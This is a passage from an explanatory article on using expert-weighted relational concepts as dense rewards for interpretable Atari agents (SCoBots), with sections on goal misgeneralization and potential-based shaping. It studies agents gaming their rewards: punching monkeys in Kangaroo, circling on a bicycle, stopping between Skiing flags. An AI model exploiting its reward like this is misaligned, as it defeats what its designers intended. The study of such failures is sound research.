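# Human expert feedback on relational concepts as a dense reward in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

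## Sparse rewards, misaligned goals and concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designers choose the reward, often the points in a game. This approach has two well-known weaknesses. If rewards are rare, the agent learns slowly or not at all. Even an agent that earns plenty of reward may have learned to pursue something its designers did not intend.

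One proposed remedy for sparse rewards and misaligned goals is feedback from a human expert on relational concepts. A relational concept is a named quantity, such as distance or speed, that a program can compute from one or more objects on the screen. The expert decides which quantities matter and how much, and the agent turns them into an extra reward at every step. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) tried this on Atari games with Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which choose their actions using only human-readable concepts.

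### The basic terms, in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent. The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to act. Here the last few screen frames serve as the state, since they show where the paddles and ball are and how fast they are moving. An *action* is what the agent can do at one time step: move up, move down or stay put. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action or, more often, into a probability for each action. After every action, the game moves to a new state and gives the agent a *reward* of +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise. This is called the environment reward, or external reward, because it comes from the task itself.

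The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Delfosse and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a point 60 steps away counts for about 0.55 and a point 500 steps away for less than 0.01. Most games and policies involve chance, so the aim is the highest *expected* return. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

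Many training methods let the agent play for a while and then adjust its policy. Actions that came before a better return than usual become more probable, and the others become less probable.

### When reward is rare, and when it is hard to trace

A sparse reward is an environment reward that is zero at almost every step, while a dense reward gives information at every step or nearly so. A method that learns from returns has nothing to adjust if every return in a stretch of play is zero. The usual example of sparsity, also used in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019), is the game Montezuma's Revenge. The player moves between rooms full of keys, doors and torches, and is rewarded only for finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that explores by trying random actions has to hit on a whole sequence by luck before it can learn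 anything from it. If a reward required twenty correct choices in a row, each among four actions, random play would find it about once in a trillion attempts. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, until then, the agent wanders without any signal and may get stuck in familiar behaviour that brings no reward.

Pong is a milder case. Delfosse and colleagues estimated how long a beginner takes to win a point. The computer opponent easily reaches a flat shot, so a beginner scores only with a sharply angled one, which requires hitting the ball with the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle. They put the chance of that at 6 in 156 and the chance that the opponent then misses at 78%, which gives about 3% per attempt, or some 33 attempts per point. At roughly 60 steps per attempt, a point takes about 2,000 steps. When they measured it, an agent acting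 at random needed 2,230 on average. Both figures count only points won. Random play loses a game by nearly 21 points, and those −1 rewards also carry some information, so Pong is less sparse than the figures suggest.

Difficult credit assignment is a different problem, in which the agent receives a reward but cannot tell which of its actions earned it. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the question to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They list delayed rewards and sparse rewards as separate obstacles to answering it. *SpikeCredit* (2026) points out that many different accounts of what helped at each step fit the same final outcome. An agent that sees only the outcome cannot choose between them.

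The Atari game Skiing shows that the problem can arise even when rewards are not sparse. The agent receives a penalty of between 3 and 7 at every step for the time that has passed. The skier must also pass between pairs of flags, but the penalty for missing them comes as one large sum at the end of the run. Nothing connects this sum to the moment, hundreds of steps earlier, when the skier went round a flag on the wrong side.

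Sparse rewards may slow learning more because the agent rarely finds them than because they make credit hard to assign. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) solves a simple case exactly. An agent makes a series of movements towards a target and receives one reward at the end, which is high if it stopped close to the target and almost zero otherwise, minus a penalty for effort. How fast it learns depends on how often its slightly random attempts land on the target, which falls off like a bell curve with distance. Learning time therefore grows exponentially with the square of the starting error. By the paper's formula, an agent whose first attempts centre five target-widths away needs around fifty times as long as one that starts four widths away, where the width includes the spread of the agent's own exploration. Cutting the movement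 into more steps makes credit harder to assign but hardly changes the time needed to reach the target. It only adds a shorter phase afterwards in which the agent straightens its path.

In the same model, if the target is wide enough, the reward becomes a smooth penalty on distance and the exponential delay disappears. A reward for keeping the paddle near the ball has much the same effect, which is a reason to expect an expert's reward to help most where few actions are rewarded. The model is very simple, though. Its policy is linear, the agent does not react to anything that happens along the way, and what it learns about one time step does not carry over to the next. Vastola and Rajan do not claim that the result holds in every environment.

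### Two sources of misaligned goals

An agent can learn quickly and still learn the wrong thing. Its goal is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers intended. "Goal" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as solving the corresponding task, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or wants anything.

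One source of misaligned goals is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, against a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right because, although the reward was correct, going right and getting the coin produced the same reward in every training level.

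Counting coins is a poor way to detect this, because an agent on its way to the right runs into many of them by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come from better survival rather than from pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues also examined the component of their agent that estimates future reward. Its estimate rose near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

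Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute for the real goal when the substitute is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because it is denser than the true reward. They illustrate the second possibility with a maze in which the agent collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half were useless. Picking up keys happens more often than opening chests and was associated with reward in training. They offer this explanation only as a likely one, but if it is right, sparse rewards contribute to misaligned goals as well as slow learning.

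More training on the same levels may not help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose a substantial amount of true reward by pursuing the substitute goal there. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training. A policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible average return, it can stop at this misaligned policy whenever α is no larger than ε. This proves only that the failure can happen, and a few distinguishing levels may be enough to prevent it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, their agents did far better at going to the coin.

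Shortcuts also seem to occur in games that researchers did not build to produce them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests on 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games, most meant to be simpler than the originals. Every type of agent performed worse across the set as a whole. A lower score shows that an agent relied on something the alteration changed, but it does not by itself show whether the agent was pursuing a different goal or had only become worse at playing.

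The other source of misaligned goals is the reward itself. A reward is ill-defined if the behaviour that maximises it is not the behaviour the designers want. Shah and colleagues discuss this as *specification gaming*. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and free her joey, but punching the monkeys that get in her way earns more points over time. An agent that stays on the bottom floor and punches monkeys is therefore correctly pursuing the reward it was given.

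The score helps to tell the two cases apart. As Langosco and colleagues note, an agent with an ill-defined reward behaves in an unintended way and scores well, while an agent that has learned a shortcut scores badly once the shortcut stops working. More varied levels can expose a shortcut, provided that the reward is reliable in those levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume. But more variety will not get the kangaroo upstairs as long as punching earns more reward, so the reward itself has to change.

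### Concepts, and why control needs relations

An agent that runs on an ordinary deep network is hard for an expert to correct, because the values the network computes between the input pixels and the action have no names. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts a set of named concepts and computes its output from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) writes this as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into a list of concepts and f turns those concepts into the output. In the paper's medical example, the input is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical measures such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and the output is an arthritis grade. The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as for the final grade.

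Since f does not take the x-ray itself as input, a radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that one value, and f then recomputes the grade. The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441). In a second task, identifying bird species from photographs, the best one was wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the standard network. However, according to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), concept values can carry additional information about the input, and f may come to rely on this leaked information instead of on the concepts. The concept names then explain less than they appear to, and corrections become less effective. Proposed remedies include training g and f separately and allowing each concept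 only the values yes and no.

Koh and colleagues worked with single images, in which properties such as the colour of a bird's wing are very useful. Delfosse and colleagues argue that control tasks also require relations between objects, because the agent acts among objects that move and affect one another. In Pong, the agent cannot decide which way to move from the height of the ball or the paddle alone. It needs to know which is higher and where the ball is heading, which requires positions from two moments. A neural network can work out such relations from raw positions, but it represents them in unlabelled numbers, where no expert can inspect them.

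Relations matter just as much for the reward. Suppose an expert could put weights only on single positions, such as the heights of the paddle and the ball. No choice of weights would reward the agent for keeping the paddle near the ball, because a weighted sum of the two heights either rewards moving the paddle as far as possible in one direction or ignores the paddle altogether. If the distance between paddle and ball is itself a concept, the expert can reward staying close with a single negative weight on that distance.

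### Two senses of "intrinsic reward"

An expert reward is one that the agent computes from its own concepts with an expert's weights. It could also be called intrinsic, since it arises inside the agent and not in the game, but in research on exploration an intrinsic reward is a bonus for curiosity or novelty, such as for reaching states the agent has rarely visited. Aubret and colleagues stress that such a bonus needs no expert supervision and must not depend on what the observations mean. They also distinguish *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, which describe why an agent acts, from *internal* and *external*, which describe where the reward is located. A student who does mathematics homework out of interest has an intrinsic motive, while a classmate who does it for the grade has an extrinsic one. Under these definitions, an expert reward is internal but extrinsic, because it comes from inside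 the agent and serves a purpose somebody else has chosen.

A novelty bonus can lead an agent to a hidden key in Montezuma's Revenge even if no one knows where the key is. But the bonus contains no information about what the designers want, so an agent in CoinRun cannot learn from it that the coin matters and the wall does not. An expert reward can provide this information if the expert knows the task well enough to choose the right concepts and weights.

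## How relations become a policy and a reward

A SCoBot chooses its actions in three steps, and a person can read the output of each one. An *object extractor* turns the last few screen frames into a list of objects with properties such as position and size. A *relation extractor* computes relational concepts from these objects. An *action selector* then picks an action from the relational concepts. Delfosse and colleagues write the sequence as

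s_t → Ω_t → Γ_t → a_t

where s_t is the state at time step t, Ω_t is the list of objects, Γ_t is the list of relational concepts and a_t is the action. If ω, μ and ρ stand for the object extractor, the relation extractor and the action selector, the whole policy is

π(s) = ρ(μ_F(ω(s)))

Here F is the list of functions that the relation extractor applies. A concept bottleneck model of the form f(g(x)) has one layer of concepts between input and output, while a SCoBot has two, one for objects and one for relations. An expert can therefore look for mistakes and correct them in either layer.

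Designers can train the object extractor on images beforehand and write the functions in F by hand, so that only the action selector has to be trained by reinforcement learning. This is a much smaller problem than learning to find objects, relate them and act on them all at once.

### From frames to objects

Delfosse and colleagues obtained their object lists with *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), software built for Atari games. It lists each object's category, position, size and colour, and its orientation where the game needs one, as for the player in Skiing. In Pong it finds three moving objects (the two paddles and the ball) and two score displays. SCoBots also receive each object's previous position.

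OCAtari can find objects either by searching a known region of the image for pixels of a known colour or by reading the 128 bytes of the game's memory. The search needs the region as well as the colour because, in Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores. To learn what each byte of memory means, the developers compared the bytes with the positions of objects on the screen and changed single bytes to see what moved. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than searching the image, and it does not lose objects that blink or overlap.

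SCoBots trained on these lists therefore receive almost perfect information about where everything is. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) later built a SCoBot with a learned object extractor, whose errors carried over into the following steps.

### From objects to relations

The relation extractor involves no learning. It applies the same functions at every step, and the same objects always give the same numbers. Delfosse and colleagues used these:

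| Relation | Objects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | two | signed difference in x and in y |
| Euclidean distance | two | length of the straight line between them |
| Trajectory | two | point on one object's path that lies closest to the other object |
| Centre | two | midpoint of the line between them |
| Speed | one | pixels moved per step |
| Velocity | one | movement per step in x and in y, with direction |
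| Colour | one | a named category, such as red |

The list can also contain the identity function, which returns a property unchanged. The action selector can then use the paddle's height, for example, as well as its distance from the ball. An expert who needs another quantity can write a new function and add it to the list.

A neural network takes a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, but the number of objects on the screen varies. Grandien and colleagues explain that the designer therefore decides in advance how many objects of each category to include. At every step, the program sorts the objects in each category by their distance from the player and numbers them in that order. It drops any objects beyond the limit and fills any empty slots with zeros.

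In a SCoBot's rules, "Monkey1" means whichever monkey is nearest at the moment, which may be a different animal a second later. Zeros are also ambiguous. The ball's distance from the paddle is zero both when the ball touches the centre of the paddle and when there is no ball on the screen, so a reward for small distances would also reward the agent whenever the ball is missing.

The vector also grows quickly as objects are added. The full set contains each distance in both directions, so three moving objects give six ordered pairs, each with a horizontal and a vertical distance. Six of these twelve numbers are the other six with the sign reversed.

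### From relations to a decision tree

The action selector starts as a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It learns from returns using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much a single update can change action probabilities. Training on 20 million frames took about four hours on a computer with one graphics card.

Unlike its inputs, this network's hidden units have no names, so the last step would still be opaque. Delfosse and colleagues therefore convert the trained network into a decision tree. Each branching point compares one concept with a threshold, and each path ends in an action. In one path they print for Skiing, the last comparison shows that the flag is more than 15 pixels to the right of the player, so the action is RIGHT.

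An exact conversion is possible in principle for the type of network they use, but the resulting tree can be enormous. In the published version of their paper they use an approximate method called VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER uses the trained network as a teacher:

1. The network plays some games. The program records every state it reaches and the action it chooses there.
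2. The program fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays some games. For every state the tree reaches, the program records the action the network would have chosen.
4. The program adds the new records to the old ones and fits a new tree. It repeats this step and the one before it many times, and keeps the tree that does best in a final comparison.

The tree has to play the game itself because its mistakes lead to situations the network rarely reaches, such as a paddle far below an approaching ball. Records from the network's games alone would contain few examples of how to recover.

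Copying every decision equally well would also waste much of the tree. While the ball is moving away, almost any action will do, but just before it reaches the paddle, a wrong move loses the point. VIPER therefore picks its training examples with a probability proportional to

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the return the teacher can expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it takes its own preferred action. The difference is the cost of the worst possible mistake.

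A PPO network does not estimate Q, so Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action. Suppose the network gives 0.98 to moving up and 0.01 to each of two other actions. The state's weight is then ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the weight is only about 0.29, so the program picks the first state about sixteen times as often. The weight measures how strongly the network favors one action. This is a reasonable guide to how much a mistake would matter, but a network can also strongly favor one action when the choice matters little.

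Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Pong, running it for 80 rounds of ten games each. It produced a 769-node tree that won every point, as its teacher did. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

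A tree with 769 nodes contains 384 comparisons, too many for most people to follow as a whole. A single decision is much easier to check, because the deepest trees in the test made at most 16 comparisons before choosing an action. An expert can easily find out why an agent moved up in a given frame, but it is much harder to rule out strange behavior in other frames.

The conversion can also lower the score. Grandien and colleagues turned their networks into if-then rules with a different method, ECLAIRE. In Pong, with accurate object lists and the full set of relations, the score fell from 17.4 for the network to 4.8 for the rules. With a smaller set of relations chosen by hand, the score fell only from 19.0 to 15.0. In Boxing, with the full set, it barely fell, from 93.0 to 91.2. They trained each network only once, so small differences mean little, but the drop to 4.8 is large. They also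 found the rules hard to interpret, partly because several rules with different actions could apply to the same state. A tree avoids that problem because every state follows exactly one path.

The readable policy is a copy of the network, whichever method produces it. The reward shapes only the network, so the copy can be no better aligned than the network is.

### The expert reward

The relational concepts can serve as ingredients for a reward as well as inputs to the policy. Delfosse and colleagues define the expert reward as a weighted sum:

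R^exp(Γ_t) = Σ α_g · g, summed over all concepts g in Γ_t

Each weight α_g is a number that the expert chooses. During training, the agent receives the sum of the two rewards at every step:

r_t = R(s_t, a_t) + R^exp(Γ_t)

The first term is the environment reward. Once training is over, the policy needs neither term, because it acts on the concepts alone.

A positive weight rewards the agent for making a quantity larger, and a negative weight for making it smaller. A weight of zero leaves a concept out of the reward, though the policy may still use it. The size of the weight sets how much each unit of the quantity changes the reward. If the weight on a distance is −0.001, each pixel of distance lowers the reward by 0.001 at every step.

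A weight only makes sense for a quantity that can increase or decrease, so a colour category would first have to be converted to 0 or 1. Weights are also hard to compare because the quantities have different scales. A vertical distance in Pong can exceed 100 pixels, while a ball may move only four pixels per step. With equal weights, the distance would affect the reward far more than the velocity.

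The expert can make the weighted sum more expressive by adding functions to F. For example, to reward the agent only when the ball is within eight pixels of the paddle, the expert writes a function that returns 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, and gives it a positive weight. As defined, the reward depends only on the state, but Delfosse and colleagues note that including the action would be straightforward.

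### Pruning

An expert can also restrict what the policy may use. Delfosse and colleagues describe four kinds of pruning and illustrate them with Pong. The expert can remove objects or their properties, such as the score displays and all colour values. Removing a function from F, such as the one for colour, deletes that relation for every object. It is also possible to keep a function but stop it from applying to certain objects, so that the agent still computes the vertical distance from its paddle to the ball but no longer computes the distance to the opponent's paddle. Finally, the expert can remove actions that serve no purpose. With a bar for whatever remains after pruning, the policy becomes

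s_t → Ω_t → Ω̄_t → Γ̄_t → a_t, with a_t chosen from Ā

Fewer inputs make learning easier, because the network has less irrelevant variation to sort through, and make the final tree easier to read. Pruning can also block a shortcut, provided the expert removes every route to it. If the expert deletes only the distance between the paddles but leaves both heights in the vector, the network can recover the distance by subtraction. Other relations can leak the same information. For instance, a network that has the ball's position can work out where the opponent's paddle is from the midpoint between the two. It is safer to delete the object at the first stage, before the agent computes any relations. Delfosse and colleagues did this with the opponent in their guided Pong agent.

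Pruning restricts an agent more than a reward does. An agent with an expert reward for staying near the ball can still use the opponent's position, unless the expert has pruned that position from its inputs. If the expert removes something useful by mistake, more training can't correct the error. In Pong the opponent seems safe to remove, because the tree that won every point for Bastani and colleagues used only the position and velocity of the ball and the position and movement of its own paddle.

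The right selection differs from game to game. Delfosse and colleagues, who acted as the experts themselves, removed colour from all nine games they tested. They kept velocity in four games and the trajectory relation only in Tennis. In Skiing and Kangaroo, they limited the agent to the two nearest objects in a category. In Seaquest, they removed every relation, so the guided agent used only the categories, positions and orientations of objects.

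Even removing actions requires some knowledge of the software. According to the paper, UP and DOWN are the only useful actions in Pong, and an expert might discard FIRE, LEFT and RIGHT. However, the Farama Foundation's documentation lists the game's six actions as NOOP (do nothing), FIRE, RIGHT, LEFT, RIGHTFIRE and LEFTFIRE. The paddle moves only vertically, so RIGHT and LEFT must be the controls for up and down. An expert who followed the paper's explanation literally would have left the agent unable to play. The table in the paper's appendix correctly keeps RIGHT and LEFT and removes only RIGHTFIRE and LEFTFIRE.

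### One frame of Pong

The following example uses invented coordinates. As is usual for screens, x is the distance in pixels from the left edge and y is the distance from the top, so a smaller y is higher up.

| Object | Position now | Position one step ago |
|---|---|---|
| Player's paddle | (140, 120) | (140, 120) |
| Ball | (100, 90) | (96, 92) |
| Opponent's paddle | (20, 94) | (20, 97) |

The signed distance D from one object to another is the position of the second minus the position of the first, which agrees with the trees that Delfosse and colleagues print. V stands for velocity. The relation extractor then computes, among other things:

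- D(Player, Ball).x = 100 − 140 = −40
- D(Player, Ball).y = 90 − 120 = −30
- V(Ball).x = 100 − 96 = 4
- V(Ball).y = 90 − 92 = −2
- D(Player, Opponent).y = 94 − 120 = −26

The ball is 40 pixels to the left of the player's paddle and 30 pixels above it, and is moving to the right and slightly upwards. If the expert has pruned the opponent, the last number disappears and the action selector receives (−40, −30, 4, −2). One path through an invented tree might then be:

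1. Is V(Ball).x greater than 0? Yes, the ball is approaching.
2. Is D(Player, Ball).y less than −8? Yes, the ball is more than half a paddle's height above the centre of the paddle.
3. Is V(Ball).y greater than 3? No, the ball is not falling fast enough to come down to the paddle by itself.
4. The action is RIGHT, which moves the paddle up.

Without pruning, the tree might instead have checked whether the opponent's paddle is more than eight pixels higher than the player's. The opponent follows the ball, so the answer would be yes and the action would be the same. Someone watching the agent play this frame could not tell which comparison it had used.

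Now suppose the expert wants the paddle to stay level with the ball. The signed distance is unsuitable for this, since it is negative when the ball is above the paddle and positive when it is below. The Euclidean distance is always positive, but here it is 50 pixels, and much of that is a horizontal gap that the agent cannot control. The expert therefore adds the absolute vertical distance as a new function and gives it a weight of −0.001. In this frame,

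R^exp = −0.001 × |−30| = −0.03

By the next step the ball will be at a height of 88. If the paddle moves up four pixels, to 116, the gap shrinks to 28 and the expert reward is −0.028. If it moves down to 124, the gap grows to 36 and the expert reward is −0.036. The environment reward is 0 in either case because nobody has scored, and it may stay at 0 for hundreds of steps, but the expert reward is immediately higher for the better move.

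Delfosse and colleagues print their own reward for Pong with the opposite sign:

R^exp = D(Player, Ball).y

The formula does not match the text beside it, which describes a reward that is "inversely proportional to the distance" between paddle and ball and encourages the agent to stay close. If D is the size of the gap, the agent gets more reward by moving away from the ball, since a gap of 36 gives a higher reward than a gap of 28. If D is the signed distance, the agent gets the most reward by moving its paddle to the top of the screen, because the ball's height minus the paddle's height keeps increasing even after the paddle has passed the ball.

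This is probably a slip in the notation, because agents with the extra reward hit winning shots more often, which would be odd if they were avoiding the ball. The simplest reading that fits the text is a negative weight on the absolute vertical distance. "Inversely proportional" literally means one divided by the distance, which is not a weighted sum of the listed concepts. The printed formula also has no coefficient. With a weight of −1, a gap of 30 pixels would subtract 30 from the agent's reward in a single step, more than the 21 points needed to win a game.

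### What the expert has to know

The expert has to understand how the game is won to choose the relations. Vertical distance to the ball is a good guide to returning shots but not to scoring. The distance is smallest when the ball meets the centre of the paddle, but winning shots come off its ends, between five and eight pixels from the centre. This conflict is harmless when the distance has a weight of −0.001, since being seven pixels off for one step subtracts 0.007 from the reward and scoring a point adds 1. Leaving out a relation can do more damage. When Delfosse and colleagues rewarded their agent in Skiing only for its position between the flags, it learned to stop there, and they had to add a reward for speed.

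The expert also has to know which way each quantity should change, and this can vary within a game. In Kangaroo, the route to the joey leads left on one floor and right on the next, so no fixed weight on horizontal movement is correct on both. Delfosse and colleagues solved this with a short program that reverses the sign from floor to floor. It also rewards upward movement, at a fifth of the rate for horizontal movement. In the formula, the program is a new function that measures progress along the route, and the expert has to know the route to write it.

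The scale is the hardest to judge, because small amounts add up over many steps. Suppose the paddle stays 30 pixels from the ball for 60 steps, or about one attempt to score. With a weight of −0.001, it loses 0.03 per step, which comes to about 1.36 after discounting, against 0.55 for a point won at the end. A weight that looks tiny thus makes following the ball worth about two and a half times as much as winning the point:

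| Weight per pixel | Discounted cost of a 30-pixel gap over 60 steps | Compared with a point won at the end |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 13.6 | 25 times as much |
| −0.001 | 1.36 | 2.5 times as much |
| −0.0001 | 0.14 | a quarter as much |

An agent trained with the larger weights might still play Pong well, because an agent that follows the ball usually returns it. The risk is greater where the two rewards favour different behaviour.

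A weight on the expert's reward that suits one game may be useless in another. Many Atari agents train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, but SCoBots train on the game's own points. A reference human scores about 15 in Pong and about 3,000 in Kangaroo, so a penalty of a tenth of a point per step would be considerable in Pong and barely noticeable in Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues rescale the quantities from which PPO computes its updates, so the overall size of the reward matters less. But the rescaling applies to the combined reward, so it does not correct a poor ratio between the expert's part and the game's.

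An agent can end up collecting only the extra reward. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) describes a model that learns if-then rules about relations between objects and received an extra reward term in Pong. Two versions of the model had ten training runs each, and in three runs of one version and two of the other, the agent earned only the extra reward. The term was not necessarily too large, since the agents may have failed to discover how to score. Either way, the agent made no progress at the game, but an expert who looked only at the total would have seen it earning reward.

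## What an added reward can and cannot change

An added reward can make ignoring the task the best possible policy, so that even an agent that learns perfectly goes wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on part of every circle and lost none on the rest.

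Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a bicycle on a short track. Every move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal makes a step forward give 2, while a step back still gives -1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect more than 100 by repeating this without ever reaching the goal. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a similar case in which a football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

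### A bonus for staying close

Discounting limits how much a repeated bonus can add up to, but it does not remove the problem. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is one step from a goal that pays 10 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. The agent can either finish or wait where it is. To draw it towards the goal, an expert has added a bonus of 2 for every step it spends waiting nearby. Finishing at once earns 10, while waiting forever earns

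2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20

The agent also has no reason to wait for a while and then finish, because waiting n steps before finishing is worth 20 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ in total, which rises with every step of delay. The Skiing agent that stopped between the flags had found much the same loophole.

In general, a bonus of b per step outweighs a goal worth G when b exceeds (1 − γ)G. This threshold is 1 in this example, but it would be only 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.99, as in SCoBots.

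### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the environment reward. By their theorem, the task with the extra reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the task without it.

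In the example, let the potential be 2 near the goal and 0 at the goal. Finishing now earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 8. Each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, which adds up to −2 over an endless wait. Finishing is better by 10, just as it was before anyone added a bonus:

| Added reward | Finish now | Wait forever | Advantage of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 per step for staying close | 10 | 20 | −10 |
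| Potential of 2 nearby, 0 at the goal | 8 | −2 | 10 |

The added reward still guides the agent toward the goal. If the potential is 2 near the goal and 0 further away, the agent receives 1.8 when it comes close and loses 2 if it leaves again. The loss comes one step later and is discounted by 0.9, so the round trip adds 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, and the agent gains nothing by circling.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

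[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. The best policy is still best and, as Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

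Whether potential-based rewards speed up learning depends on the choice of potential, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will. Wiewiora (2011, first published in 2003) proved that, for certain learners, adding these rewards leads to the same updates as leaving them out and starting from suitable estimates of future reward. For these learners, the potential acts as a first guess about which states are promising, which experience can correct if it is wrong. The proof covers methods that learn the values Q(s, a), which a SCoBot's PPO network does not learn.

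The ideal guess is the optimal value function V*, the return that the best policy can expect from each state. In the example, V* near the goal is 10. With V* as the potential, finishing earns 10 − 10 = 0, while a step of waiting earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. A mistake now brings a negative reward immediately, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. An expert who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. For a grid on which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell used the negative of the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

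### What the proof assumes

The potential must be a bounded, fixed function of the state. If there is no discounting, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state from which the agent can earn no more reward.

When an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero, and the agent can often influence where the episode ends. Forbes and colleagues explain that the remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Suppose the agent in the example could also end the episode through another exit with a reward of 9, and the designer had left a potential of 5 there. The total for that exit would be 9 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 11.5, against 8 for the goal. With the potential set to zero at both the exit and the goal, the exit's total is 7 and the goal's is 8, so the goal is again the better choice.

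Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 can also undo the cancellation. In the example, the 1.8 for coming close would become 1 and the −2 for leaving would become −1. A round trip would then earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent would again benefit from going back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that potential-based rewards are the only additions certain to preserve the optimal policies if the designer knows nothing about how actions lead from one state to another. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extends this to designers who know that some moves between states are impossible, for example because objects cannot jump across the screen. The result still holds if, wherever two different next states are possible, the agent's choice of action might determine which one follows.

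Even without a guarantee, an added reward of another form may do no harm in a particular game. For example, a bonus of 0.5 per step for waiting near the goal would add only 5 in total, so finishing would still be better.

### Why a weighted sum of concepts has no guarantee

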